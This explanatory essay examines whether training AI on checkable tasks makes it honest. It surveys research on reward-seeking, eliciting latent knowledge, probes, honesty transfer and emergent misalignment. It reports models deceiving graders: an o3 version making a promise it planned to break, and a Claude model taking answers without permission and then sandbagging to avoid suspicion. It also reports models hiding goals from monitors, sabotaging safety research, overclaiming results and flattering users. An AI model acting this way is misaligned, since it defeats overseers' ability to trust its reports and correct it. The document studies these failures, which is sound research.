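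Making the reward for proven bugs much larger doesn't solve the problem either, because the model starts to call correct programs buggy. For the Python models, the predicted ceiling was a pr/b of about 2.2. At a pr/b of 2, both models still recognised nearly 80% of correct programs, about as many as before training. At 3, they recognised only 45% and 52%. Bottman and Oblomkov recommend a large reward at first, while the model learns to find proofs, and a smaller one later. In three runs on harder puzzles, a model trained this way stayed at least 67% honest at the reduced reward, while the same model trained at that reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15%.

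A model that calls buggy programs correct might be bluffing, or it might have lost the ability to tell the difference. To find out which, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a probe on the puzzle model's internal activity before reinforcement learning began, then applied it unchanged to ten models whose honesty had collapsed. Given a random pair of puzzles, one with a buggy program and one with a correct program, the probe ranked them correctly 92% to 99% of the time. The models therefore still carried information that contradicted their answers. But the probe's scores had shifted, so its original cut-off would have misclassified more than half of the relevant puzzles in every model. Anyone using such a probe to catch bluffing would have to keep adjusting the cut-off.

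These were small models, trained for at most 200 steps, and many of the results come from a single run. But the comparison between pr and b doesn't depend on model size, and developers of larger models also have to decide how much to reward a model for saying "I found no problems".

### What the model aims at

A model can learn to guess or bluff without any idea that it has a grader. A more capable model may work out how its developers score it and start aiming at the score. Alexander Meinke of the safety organisation Apollo Research calls this reward-seeking, and in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) he distinguishes it from reward hacking. In a well-known case of reward hacking, a program that had learned a boat-racing game steered in circles to collect points, though it had no concept of a reward. A model that doesn't cheat on a coding test because it thinks a grader would probably notice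 is reward-seeking without hacking. A reward-seeking model is a kind of evaluation simulator, so developers can't tell it from an honest model by its good record alone.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to test whether a model tries to satisfy its grader or its users. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents claiming, for example, that its grader prefers single quotation marks in code while users prefer double ones. They trained a second copy on documents claiming the reverse. Each copy should use the style it was taught is preferred by whichever party the model tries to satisfy. They put the claims in training documents because a capable model might recognise a test if the claims appeared in a question.

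They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's model o3, saved at different points in a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. This trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. The models' choices between users, OpenAI's leadership and European law changed much less, so the models were not just becoming more responsive to authority in general.

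Højmark and colleagues then replaced quotation marks with honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then finds that it can finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
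| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the late version recalled that OpenAI's leadership regards any broken promise as a failure. It then concluded that the grader would only run the tests, and made the promise while planning to break it. In its written reasoning, it called this "explicit deception". The 9% is also worrying, because anyone who tested both versions while the models believed that honesty earned reward would have concluded that the later one was more trustworthy.

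Training that rewards cheating makes this worse. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to reward-hack shifted towards the grader's preferred coding style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. Such training can also lead to misconduct outside coding.

The effect didn't appear when vigji (2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after RLVR. So RLVR doesn't always produce reward-seeking that this method can detect, and we don't yet know what made o3 different.

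Højmark and colleagues describe related behaviour that Anthropic has reported in its Claude models. One version of Claude Mythos accessed the right answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In about 5% of the training episodes Anthropic sampled from Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that it was aware of being graded, even where neither the task nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

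Even a model that wanted to stay honest might tell its grader something it thought false. If it believes one answer is right but knows the grader expects another, it might give the expected answer because it reasons that training would otherwise make it less honest. A model that cared only about reward would give the same answer.

A model that says what it believes loses reward whenever its answer differs from the answer key. This does no harm when the model is mistaken, but when the model is right and the key is wrong, training penalizes it for telling the truth.

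### Which habits grow with success

Reinforcement learning makes successful answers more common, along with any habits that tend to accompany success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to work out how a trait spreads when it is associated with having more offspring. The paper's estimates closely matched the changes measured in language models.

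Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 30% of its answers, and 80% of those answers pass the check, compared with 60% of the others. The overall pass rate is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 66%. If one round of training made answers more common in proportion to their reward, the share that involve thinking about the grader would rise from 30% to 0.24/0.66, or about 36%. The habit would spread because it is correlated with passing, even though the developer never meant to reward it.

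The same mechanism could work in Musk's favour. If a model passes more often when it double-checks its reasoning or looks for evidence against its first idea, those habits will spread too, and they are much of what we mean by truth-seeking. When the checks are sound, these habits should earn a good deal of reward. Premise 2 is plausible to that extent, since it would be surprising if training on hard physics problems taught a model nothing about looking for mistakes.

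Training on many different subjects could favour reward-seeking as well as truth-seeking over narrow tricks, because both are general strategies. Working out what the grader will accept helps with both coding and maths, whereas a trick for passing one company's coding tests doesn't help with a maths problem. *Physics of RL* presents a simple mathematical model in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still take over if the training is diverse enough. This remains a hypothesis about real training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a way to measure which pressures in training make a trait more common, which should help researchers test such ideas.

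Seeking the truth and predicting what the verifier will accept both work across many environments, so variety alone doesn't determine which one training favors. That depends on how often the verifier is wrong. When it accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one, a model that predicts what will pass can get more reward than a model that works out what is true. Real verifiers make mistakes, so a long training run favors the model that predicts what will pass, unless its developers find the mistakes first.

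Musk's preference for testing against reality helps, because it is harder to cheat on a rocket engine test than on a set of coding tests. Better checks reduce the extra reward for studying the grader, and a developer can reduce it further by rewarding honest uncertainty and not over-rewarding verdicts that nobody has checked. But even perfect checks would only make the two strategies earn equal reward. Premise 2 is still right about skill, and right that training can encourage some of the habits of a truth-seeker. But its inference from a model's success to its motives fails, and a formal result shows that a model's right answers in training don't determine its answers to unchecked questions.

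## Why right answers in training leave unchecked answers open

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked in 2021 whether a model trained to answer honestly where people can check it will stay honest where they can't. In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* he proposed testing this with French. A model trained to predict French text must have learned a good deal about grammar, word meanings and tone, because all three help predict the next word. Developers who speak no French can check its answers about grammar in a textbook and about meaning in a dictionary, and train it until those answers are right. They then ask whether the writer of a sentence sounds angry or sad. The model has probably learned enough to answer correctly, but the developers can't be sure that it will.

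This is premise 3 (carry-over), assuming the model already has the skill. Christiano thought the developers could improve their chances by also training the model to give plausible answers. Even someone who knows no French can reject an answer that only translates a word when the question was about its tone. Enough such checks would leave only models that tell the truth and models that bluff very convincingly, and telling the truth might be easier to learn. He put the chance of a strongly positive result at about 50%. A sceptic commenting on his post put the chance of a negative result above 80%, because rewarding answers that look right has often produced answers that only look right.

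### The diamond and the camera

Later that year, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the general problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. The term means getting a model to report what it knows about things its questioners can't see.

Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the camera will show after each possible series of actions, then carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. In some of those videos, the diamond looks safe only because a thief has left a fake or tampered with the camera. To predict such a video correctly, the AI must in some sense know about the trick. So the developers add a component, called a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

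Two different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator checks the AI's own model of the vault for the diamond and reports the result. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and reports that. Both give the same answers in every simple case, so they have the same error in training. But when a thief leaves a perfect fake, the direct translator will report that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator will report that it is still there.

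Better training data only partly solves the problem. The developers could have one person operate the vault, try to fool the others, and then supply the true answers. This would catch a reporter that simulates the people who were fooled, but not one that simulates the best reasoning humans could do from the same evidence. That reporter would still miss a trick that relied on physics no human understands. Christiano and colleagues found a similar gap when they imagined AI assistants teaching people more science. They were looking for the worst case and rejected any method for which they could describe one plausible failure, so their argument shows that dishonest reporters are possible, but not that they are likely.

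### Definitions of an honest model

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem mathematically. In one example, a model answers questions about the weather from a report of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The developers can reward correct answers about these three, but not about sunshine, because they have no measurement of it. The model may still be able to infer sunshine from the rest of the report.

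Call the true answer to a question Y, and everything the model observes o. An answer is truthful if it equals Y. An answer y is honest if the model considers it at least as likely as any alternative y′:

P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = y′ | o),

where P stands for the model's own probabilities. For a model to count as honest, all its answers must be honest, including those it gives in conditions that never came up in training.

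An evaluation simulator instead chooses the answer y that maximizes P(E = y | o), where E is the answer the evaluator believes. This generalizes the human simulator, since the evaluator can also be a program or another model.

Friedl and colleagues first prove an encouraging result for questions that the available evidence settles, meaning that anyone who understood the world perfectly would be certain of the answer. As a model becomes more capable, its picture of the world gets closer to the truth, and at some point it gives the true answer a probability above one half. From then on, its best guess is always right, so being honest and being truthful are the same.

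The evidence on the effects of a minimum wage doesn't settle the question in this way, but rewarding truth can still encourage honesty. If a football referee earned a bonus for every call that an infallible video review confirmed, his best strategy would be to call what he thought most likely happened, even though he would sometimes be wrong. Musk is right about such cases when he says that reality is the best verifier.

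### When the evaluator can be wrong

The other two theorems are about evaluators that make mistakes. Random mistakes do little damage. Suppose an engineer labels computer programs as correct or buggy, and she mislabels one in ten, with no way to predict which. A model that tells the truth will match her label nine times in ten and can't do better.

Predictable mistakes are worse. Suppose she passes 70% of the programs with a certain timing fault, and the model can recognise the fault. The model is then rewarded 70% of the time for calling those programs correct and only 30% of the time for calling them buggy. Friedl and colleagues prove that if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes like this during training, every robustly capable model is an evaluation simulator. "Robustly capable" means that the model always gives the answer with the highest expected reward. Real models don't always do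 that, so the theorem is better evidence of what training favours than of how a particular model will turn out.

Their impossibility theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training. The engineer labels only simple programs and labels them all correctly. One model learns to predict whether a program is correct, while another, the simulator, learns to predict her label. Both get a perfect score in training and differ only later, on programs with faults too subtle for her to notice. If she would make a mistake anywhere outside the training questions, a training method that does not favor one capable model over another may produce the simulator.

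A case with numbers shows how little the training record reveals. Suppose that the evaluator is right about all 1,000 yes-or-no questions used in training but would be wrong about 30 of 100 new ones, and that both models know all the answers:

| | Correct in training (of 1,000) | True answers to new questions (of 100) | New answers the evaluator would accept (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest model | 1,000 | 100 | 70 |
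| Evaluation simulator | 1,000 | 70 | 100 |

Someone who began by thinking the honest model and the simulator equally likely should still think so after training, because both were certain to give the same answers. Another million questions of the same kind wouldn't help tell them apart. If the developers then let this evaluator grade answers to the new questions, the simulator would score higher, and training on those grades would make an honest model less honest.

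Checking a few questions from outside the evaluator's competence would help far more. If the developers found a better check and applied it to ten of the new questions chosen at random, they would have only about a 2% chance of missing all 30 on which the models differ. This would expose a model that simulates the original evaluator, but not one that simulates the better check.

### From the test stand to the minimum wage

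Much the same problem arises when a model trained on physics is asked about politics. If an engine on a test stand produces too little thrust, the evaluator can see this from the instruments, so an honest model and a simulator both report it. But if they are asked whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, the honest model gives its best reading of the mixed evidence, while the simulator gives whatever answer its evaluator would accept.

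Training a model only on readings from instruments such as thrust gauges would not make it honest. Musk could correctly reply that the model would have no political evaluator to simulate, because a thrust gauge measures only thrust. But as Højmark and colleagues point out, when there is no grader, nothing ties a reward-seeking model's behaviour to what its developers intended.

Chatbots usually have human evaluators too, since developers commonly train them on people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Those ratings can contain mistakes that a model can learn. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows how raters' tendency to prefer answers that endorse the opinion in the user's question can make a model trained on their ratings more sycophantic. The paper conjectures that the effect is larger when the person asking also rates the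 answer. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* has a comic version, in which someone asks a simulator for a superintelligent insight and hears that the people they already dislike cause all problems.

### How far the theorems reach

The impossibility theorem is about what training could produce, and it would hold even if honest models were a hundred times as likely as simulators. It therefore doesn't refute Musk's claim that learning from reality improves the odds of getting an honest model. It does refute his stronger statement to Patel that an AI that discovers new physics must be extremely truth-seeking, at least if he meant it to cover what the AI tells us about other subjects.

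Friedl and colleagues call a training method indifferent between two models if, for all its developers know, it may produce either. It follows almost immediately that those developers can't be certain of getting the honest model. The theorem is useful mainly because it shows that they lack a reason to expect honesty that doesn't come from the model's score.

The theorems also assume that every question has a definite answer and that the model and its questioners mean the same thing by the question. "How many people earn the minimum wage?" comes close to meeting these assumptions, but "Is the tax system fair?" may not, and philosophers disagree about whether it has a true answer. The two theorems about truthfulness and learnable mistakes also assume that an answer doesn't change the world it describes, but a widely used chatbot's prediction about an election might affect the election. The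 impossibility theorem doesn't depend on this assumption.

Even the honest model in these theorems might not be a good adviser, because it gives only the answer it rates most likely, without a probability. If it were 51% confident that a minimum wage had reduced employment, it could state this as fact and still count as honest. A scoring rule such as the Brier score would reward it for reporting the 51%, but only on questions where somebody eventually learns the outcome.

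### Whether training leans towards honesty

Training favors habits that go with success, as Soubki and colleagues found. If honest answers and simulated answers pass equally often, this effect favors neither, so it matters a great deal which habit is more common to begin with.

That depends largely on what the model learned from human writing. Christiano worried that his French experiment might succeed only because the internet contains many honest explanations of French sentences and few convincing fakes. He suggested trying a game like StarCraft instead, with a model that had read nothing about it. Politics has the opposite problem, because models have read an enormous amount of confident bluffing about it.

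To answer the theorem, someone would have to show that models start out inclined to be honest where their evaluators are wrong and stay that way through long training. The versions of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested moved in the wrong direction, though that run included no safety training.

### Whether honesty is simpler

Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, and honesty looks simple. A direct translator only has to put what it knows into words, while a human simulator needs a model of how people think as well as a model of the world. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered penalizing complicated reporters, but they found a counterexample. If an AI represents a room as atoms or fields, working out how many people are in it may take a very long translation. That translation can grow as the AI's model of the world grows, while the model of a human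 stays the same size.

They thought penalizing reporters that use a lot of computation was more promising, but found possible counterexamples to that too. They did this work at the Alignment Research Center, whose *ELK prize results* discusses later proposals to detect a human simulator by giving it extra tasks that involve predicting people. A simulator could escape detection by doing badly on those tasks.

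The simulator may be easier for language models to learn than the original argument assumed. They learn from human text, so they already contain a detailed model of what people would say, and a simulator could use it with little extra learning. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as a simple goal, so the appeal to simplicity can count against honesty. Anyone who makes that appeal would have to measure whether honesty or reward-seeking is simpler for an actual model, and do so on questions where people are wrong.

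A model's preference for simple patterns probably does help it avoid learning random mistakes. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, argue that a model may ignore scattered errors because learning each one is complicated, but will learn an error with a simple pattern, such as "agree with the user". They suggest telling the model during training how good its evaluator is, then asking it at the end to answer as if an excellent evaluator will judge it.

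They tested this by training copies of a small open model on political answers with a progressive or conservative slant. During training, some copies saw a label naming each answer's slant. The researchers then asked for unbiased answers. The labelled copies scored 65% for even-handedness, and the unlabelled copies scored 50%. The original model had scored 82%, so the labels prevented a little under half of the drop. In a second test, on simple sums, the method cut false agreement with the user from 48% to 22% on average, but three of the nine runs didn't learn to use the labels. The AI model that graded the political answers was closely related to the one that wrote the training examples, so the first result is only a rough indication.

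This method doesn't need to get rid of simulation, because a model that simulates an evaluator who is never wrong gives the same answers as an honest model. The answers depend on whom the model simulates when someone asks for an unbiased evaluator. They will match the model's own beliefs if it simulates a person with all of its knowledge, but will match what a respectable newspaper would print if it simulates that newspaper's editor.

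### Looking inside the model

The impossibility theorem applies to training that depends only on a model's behaviour. If developers could read the model's beliefs, they could reward it for reporting them, whether or not anyone knew the right answer. The bluffing experiments offer some hope of this, because the probe could still distinguish buggy programs from correct ones after the models had stopped doing so in their answers.

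It is hard to know whether one has found a model's beliefs. *Two challenges for ELK* is about telling those beliefs apart from the other things a model represents, which could include what the user thinks or what most experts would say. Suppose developers train a probe on statements from physics textbooks. Educated people accept every true statement in the set, so the probe may have learned to detect either truth or accepted opinion, and its perfect record wouldn't show which. The ambiguity that the theorem shows in a model's answers can therefore recur in the probe meant to resolve it.

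The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a way round this that doesn't require finding beliefs. Normally, the model predicts that the diamond will stay on camera because the diamond is sitting there undisturbed. Developers would first identify this reason inside the model, then raise an alarm whenever the model made the same prediction for a different reason. For this to work on political questions, they would need examples where they knew that the model had answered for the right reason, which are much harder to find than examples of an undisturbed diamond.

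A convincing test of any such tool would use questions on which the model is right and its evaluators are wrong. Researchers can create some by hiding evidence from the evaluators, or by recording a model's forecasts and waiting for the outcomes. The tool would also have to keep working after developers used it in training, since a model rewarded when a probe rates it as honest might learn to get that rating without being honest.

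## How far skill and honesty spread in trained models

A model's training score isn't enough to predict how it will answer questions that nobody can check, so researchers have to measure how its behaviour carries over. Skill in maths often helps with other technical subjects, though less reliably than early results suggested. Honesty can also spread widely, but the clearest examples come from training that rewarded honesty itself.

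### From maths to other subjects

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 open models trained to reason. It used 12 tests, none of them about values or politics. Four covered maths, four covered other reasoning (science, coding, medicine and planning), and four covered tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions, answering questions in conversation and recognising made-up statements.

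They measured carry-over with a "transferability index". The relative gain on a test is the rise in the score divided by the original score. Averaging these gains over each group of tests gives

index = 100 × (average relative gain on the other tests) / (average relative gain on maths).

The index is 100 if a model's other scores rose by the same proportion as its maths scores, and negative if the other scores fell on average.

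Most of the models had gained little outside maths, and the kind of training seemed to matter most. To check this, Huan and colleagues trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same maths problems. One copy imitated a larger model's written solutions. Another learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for the right final answer. Their average scores were:

| Tests | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
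|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The table has 51.0 where the paper prints 60.0, because the paper's four scores average 51.0.) The copy that learned by reinforcement had an index of about 80 for other reasoning and 29 for tasks that need little reasoning, compared with 69 and −41 for the copy that learned by imitation. This supports Musk's position, because skill carried over better from the method closest to learning from reality than from copying someone else's answers.

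But the index makes the effect look broader than it was. On the four tests that need little reasoning, reinforcement learning produced relative gains of 182%, 9%, 1% and 14%, an average of 51.6%. Dividing that by the average maths gain of 175.9% gives the index of 29. The 182% comes from one conversation test, where the score rose from 10 to 28, and without that test the index would be about 5. Similarly, most of the index of 80 comes from a planning test on which the original model scored only 10.7, and without that test the index would be about 15. A model that starts with a very low score may partly be failing to answer in the required form, so some of the gain may not be better reasoning.

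Huan and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning changed the model less than imitation did. Reinforcement learning mostly changed how readily the model used logical words such as "But" and "So", while imitation also affected many words unrelated to the task. This may explain why the model trained with reinforcement learning kept its other skills. It also suggests that a model trained this way would keep most of the political outlook it had picked up from human writing.

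### The same problems, a different model

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (October 2026) trained two models, Qwen3-14B-Base again and Google's Gemma 3, on 48,000 maths problems from the same collection. Both got better at maths, but on many of the other tests, which covered coding, knowledge, planning and general abilities, one model improved and the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but not every other ability.

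Cheng and colleagues propose that reinforcement learning mainly changes how often a model uses strategies it already has. They sampled 16 answers to each of 240 questions from Qwen before and after training, and the average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one coding problem, the original model tried three approaches, while the trained model used the same one all 16 times. Training did more than narrow the choice, since about 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that the original model hadn't tried in its 16 attempts at that question.

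They then worked out mathematically what should happen on a new kind of question. Let F be the strategies that similar training problems favoured most, and W the strategies that work on the new question. If P₀ gives the original model's chances of choosing each strategy, then in an idealised version of long training

chance of choosing a strategy that works = P₀(F and W) / P₀(F).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers policy questions by deducing from principles 50% of the time, comparing similar cases 30% of the time and repeating common opinion 20% of the time, and that only comparing cases works. If training favoured both deduction and comparison, the model would choose comparison 0.3/0.8 = 37.5% of the time, a modest improvement. If training favoured only deduction, the model would never choose comparison, and its judgement on policy would get worse.

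So premise 3 (carry-over) may be true of one model and false of another, even if both get the same training. That would depend on which habits the physics problems reward and how the model already approached politics. Musk advises choosing true axioms and deducing what follows, a habit that maths would reinforce whether or not it suits the next question the model gets.

### Capable models that overclaim

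More capable models aren't reliably franker about the limits of their work, even in science, which suggests that truth-seeking doesn't simply come with technical skill. In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Darshil Patel and colleagues (2026) gave nine leading models 178 real requests that their company's research assistant had received from scientists and others. Three AI judges read each model's answer and opened the files it had produced. They flagged overclaiming, or presenting the work as better than it was, in almost a third of their assessments, more often than any other fault. Every model scored higher for communication than for scientific accuracy.

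The rate of overclaiming ranged from 6.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 68.2% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, and it didn't follow overall quality. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 5 had almost the same overall score, 7.46 and 7.62 out of 10, but the judges marked 9.7% of Luna's assessments for overclaiming and 32.6% of Opus's.

No human checked the judges' work. One of the three judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, favoured its own answers and ranked Luna second of the nine models, while the other two ranked Luna fourth. Favouritism may therefore explain part of the gap between Luna and Opus, but it can't explain Gemini's figure. Even if Sol marked all of Gemini's answers for overclaiming, the other two judges must have marked more than half of them on average.

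### Rewarding honesty itself

The best evidence that good behaviour can spread comes from OpenAI. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) had a language model write realistic conversations that tested 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and fairness, in 12 subjects. Each conversation came with written criteria for scoring the answer. In one conversation, the user can't find a medical trial that the assistant cited earlier, and to score well the assistant has to withdraw the claim plainly, without inventing new citations.

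These conversations made up only 5% of the model's reinforcement learning. A comparison model had the same amount of training on ordinary tasks alone. The first model did better on 44 of 53 tests of honesty, safety and good health advice, and its scores across all 53 were 9 percentage points higher on average. It was significantly better on 30 tests and significantly worse on three. It also answered 76% of graduate-level science questions correctly, against 72% for the comparison model, so there was no sign that honesty had reduced its skill.

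Jagadeesh and colleagues then used only health conversations for the 5%. The model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, and 14 of those gains were significant. When the researchers gave it coding tasks that it couldn't solve honestly, it scored 40% for not cheating, while the comparison model scored 14%. Practice at being candid about medicine made the model less likely to cheat at programming, which is roughly the kind of carry-over that premise 3 requires.

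Several controls help to explain the result:

- Rewarding general helpfulness on the same conversations produced no significant gains, so the effect came from what the developers rewarded.
- Leaving health and science out of the training still improved the model's health advice.
- On the 16 tests that used material from real users, the model improved on 14, but by an average of only 3.6 points.

Refusals account for some of the improvement. The model trained in all 12 subjects declined to answer 24% of the time on the safety tests, compared with 13% for the comparison model. Among cases where both models answered, the 12-subject model still did much better on tests of truthfulness and cheating at code. But it had no real advantage on a test of deception in written reasoning (61% for both models) or on a test of scheming (55% for both). In a separate measurement, both models cheated on impossible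 coding tasks between 47% and 50% of the time.

Jagadeesh and colleagues don't say who or what scored the answers against the criteria during training. If the grader was another AI, the model may have learned to give answers that AI scores as honest, and the same habits could earn high scores from the graders of other tests. This objection applies less to tests with a mechanical check, such as whether a model cheated on a coding task, than to tests that another model grades by judgment.

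The study is closer to politics than the maths experiments are. Its subjects included law, government and international relations, and its fairness test measured whether the model's standards would still seem fair if the parties swapped places. The average fairness score rose from 0.53 to 0.76. When Stanovich and colleagues swapped German and American cars, people with high test scores did no better than others, so it is encouraging that direct training can improve this kind of fairness in a model. But the fairness test used the same kind of conversation as the training, and it doesn't show how the model would handle a real dispute about abortion or immigration.

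The result also doesn't quite support Musk's view, because the honesty came from written standards of good conduct, which is closer to the direct training in values that he hoped to avoid. The comparison model had more practice on ordinary tasks but did worse on most of the tests. Nobody in this study trained a model on physics alone and then measured its honesty about something else.

### Learning to admit mistakes

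Honesty under questioning can spread even further from what the model was trained on. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which the model answered a school-level question and was then asked whether its answer was true. Half of the first answers were right and half were wrong, but the model always told the truth when asked about them.

The researchers also tested the model on much longer tasks with a secret goal. In one, its instructions were to book flights for a group of visitors using only American Airlines, even when that cost far more, and to keep this secret. When questioned afterwards, the original GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden goal. The trained model, which had learned to admit errors about school subjects, nearly always admitted the goal. It scored 0.98 on a scale where 1 means that it admitted every hidden goal and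 invented none.

The training made the model confess, but Li and colleagues found that the model still pursued its hidden goals as often as before and hid them just as well from an automatic monitor while it worked. In terms of premise 5 (saying so and acting on it), the training improved only what the model said.

The method also made the model less accurate, as one might expect from training it to give wrong answers half the time. Chaurasia, Tan and Li tested their own version on factual questions that the original GPT-4.1 could answer, and the trained model got 48% of them wrong. When they instead trained the model to admit its own mistakes, rather than false answers supplied by someone else, the error rate fell to 11%. This was close to the 9% they measured for the original model (elsewhere they give that figure as roughly zero).

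Unfortunately, most of the honesty disappeared too. In one test, the model had to defend a wrong answer and conceal the mistake. The first version admitted wrong answers 48 percentage points more often than it disowned right ones. The difference was only 5 points for the version trained on its own mistakes, about the same as for the original model.

Chaurasia and colleagues couldn't explain why. They suspected that a model sincerely believes its own mistakes and so learns little about honesty from admitting them, but varying how strongly it held the mistaken belief made almost no difference. The results come from one model and mostly from one run. Still, they show that honesty and accuracy can move in opposite directions, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have rejected the more honest version.

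### Thinking before answering

Some evidence suggests that reasoning itself makes models more honest, which would support Musk's argument. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models everyday dilemmas in which honesty meant giving something up. In one, a manager praises the user for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost the user a pay rise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The models favoured honesty about 80% of the time when they had to choose at once, more often when they reasoned first, and in general more often still when they reasoned for longer. Earlier experiments on people, by contrast, found that time to think tends to make them less honest.

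The arguments in a model's reasoning don't seem to fully explain whether it chooses honesty or deceit. Yuan and colleagues asked another AI to read one model's reasoning, with the final decision removed, and predict the choice. The second AI was right 97% of the time when the model went on to recommend honesty but only 53% of the time when it recommended deceit, which is close to chance. Often the reasoning before a decision to deceive was a balanced list of pros and cons that gave no sign of which way the model would go.

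Dishonest choices were also less stable than honest ones. Rewording the dilemma, asking again or adding random noise to the model's internal activity often turned a dishonest choice into an honest one, but seldom the reverse. Yuan and colleagues suggest that honesty is a stable default that a model tends to return to as it reasons.

If they are right, longer reasoning helps only because the model's default is good, and that default presumably comes from human writing and the developers' earlier training. A model with a worse default might reason its way back to the worse default. The experiment measured what models advise other people to do, and a model could recommend honesty to an employee but still tell its own user something it doesn't believe.

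### When misconduct spreads

Musk warned that training an AI to say things it doesn't believe is dangerous. The best evidence for this is emergent misalignment, where training a model in one kind of bad behaviour leads to others. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then began to give harmful advice and deceive people in conversations unrelated to code.

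Jagadeesh and colleagues found something similar when they trained a model to give false or unsafe medical advice. Its scores for health advice fell by 0.30 to 0.35 on a 0-to-1 scale, as intended, but its score on general questions about how an AI should behave fell by 0.46. A model they had first trained in good traits lost only 0.07 on the same general questions. The comparison is imperfect because the first model hadn't been through any reinforcement learning, and other long training might have protected it too.

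A model can also learn misconduct without anyone teaching it to lie. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about ways to cheat in training, then trained it on tasks where those cheats worked. At about the time it learned to cheat, it also began trying to sabotage safety research, as Jagadeesh and colleagues recount. So if a model can cheat a check, training on that check may fail to teach the truth-seeking Musk wants and may also make the model less honest elsewhere. This strengthens his case for checks that are hard to fool.

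Yet false statements in training don't always have this effect. When Betley and colleagues changed the training examples so that the user asked for insecure code to teach a class about security, the models did not become misaligned. MacDiarmid and colleagues reduced the spread of bad behaviour by changing the training instructions to allow cheating. In the self-report training, GPT-4.1 gave false answers half the time, but it became more candid because it also practised admitting them. The damage seems to depend more on whether a model is deceiving someone than on whether what it says is false.

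One proposed explanation, from Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from human writing, and later training determines which one it plays. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is probably dishonest in other ways, so training on such code favours a dishonest character. Training on the same code should not have this effect if a teacher wrote it for a class, because the teacher isn't being dishonest.

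Training a model to succeed at hard physics might also lead it to take on the character of a careful, honest scientist, which is one way Musk's argument could work. But human writing also describes scientists who did excellent work for terrible causes, and practice at physics alone may do little to stop a model from taking on their character instead. If training does shape character in this way, it is risky for a government or company to train a chatbot to tell political falsehoods, because the training might affect more than its politics.

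### Truth inside the model

If a model represented truth in the same way whatever the subject, a probe trained on physics might reveal what the model thinks is true about politics. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested how far this works, mainly on an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They collected true and false statements of five kinds:

- definitional: a triangle has three sides
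- empirical: water boils at 100°C at sea level
- logical: if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C
- fictional: Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor
- ethical: "I told the jury the correct information"

A probe trained on any one of the five kinds of statement worked well on the other four, including across facts and ethics. This supports premise 3 less than it seems to, because the ethical statements describe behaviour that people generally recognise as right or wrong. The probe may have learned to detect accepted opinion instead of moral truth. We can't infer from this result how it would classify a contested claim, such as that eating animals is wrong.

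The probes failed on lies that flatter the user. To collect these lies, Ying and colleagues asked the model science and maths questions, then repeated each one with a note from a user who claimed to be an expert and suggested an answer. If the model changed its answer to agree with the user, they counted the new answer as a sycophantic lie. Given one such lie and one honest answer, the probes picked out the lie only about 55% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

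A probe trained on every kind of example, including sycophantic lies, detected all of them well, so the signal was still there. Ying and colleagues conclude that a model represents truth in several overlapping ways, some general and some specific to a subject. They also found that training a model to be a chatbot made its sycophantic lies harder to detect. Probes trained on the four non-ethical kinds of example scored 74% on sycophantic lies before that training and 62% after.

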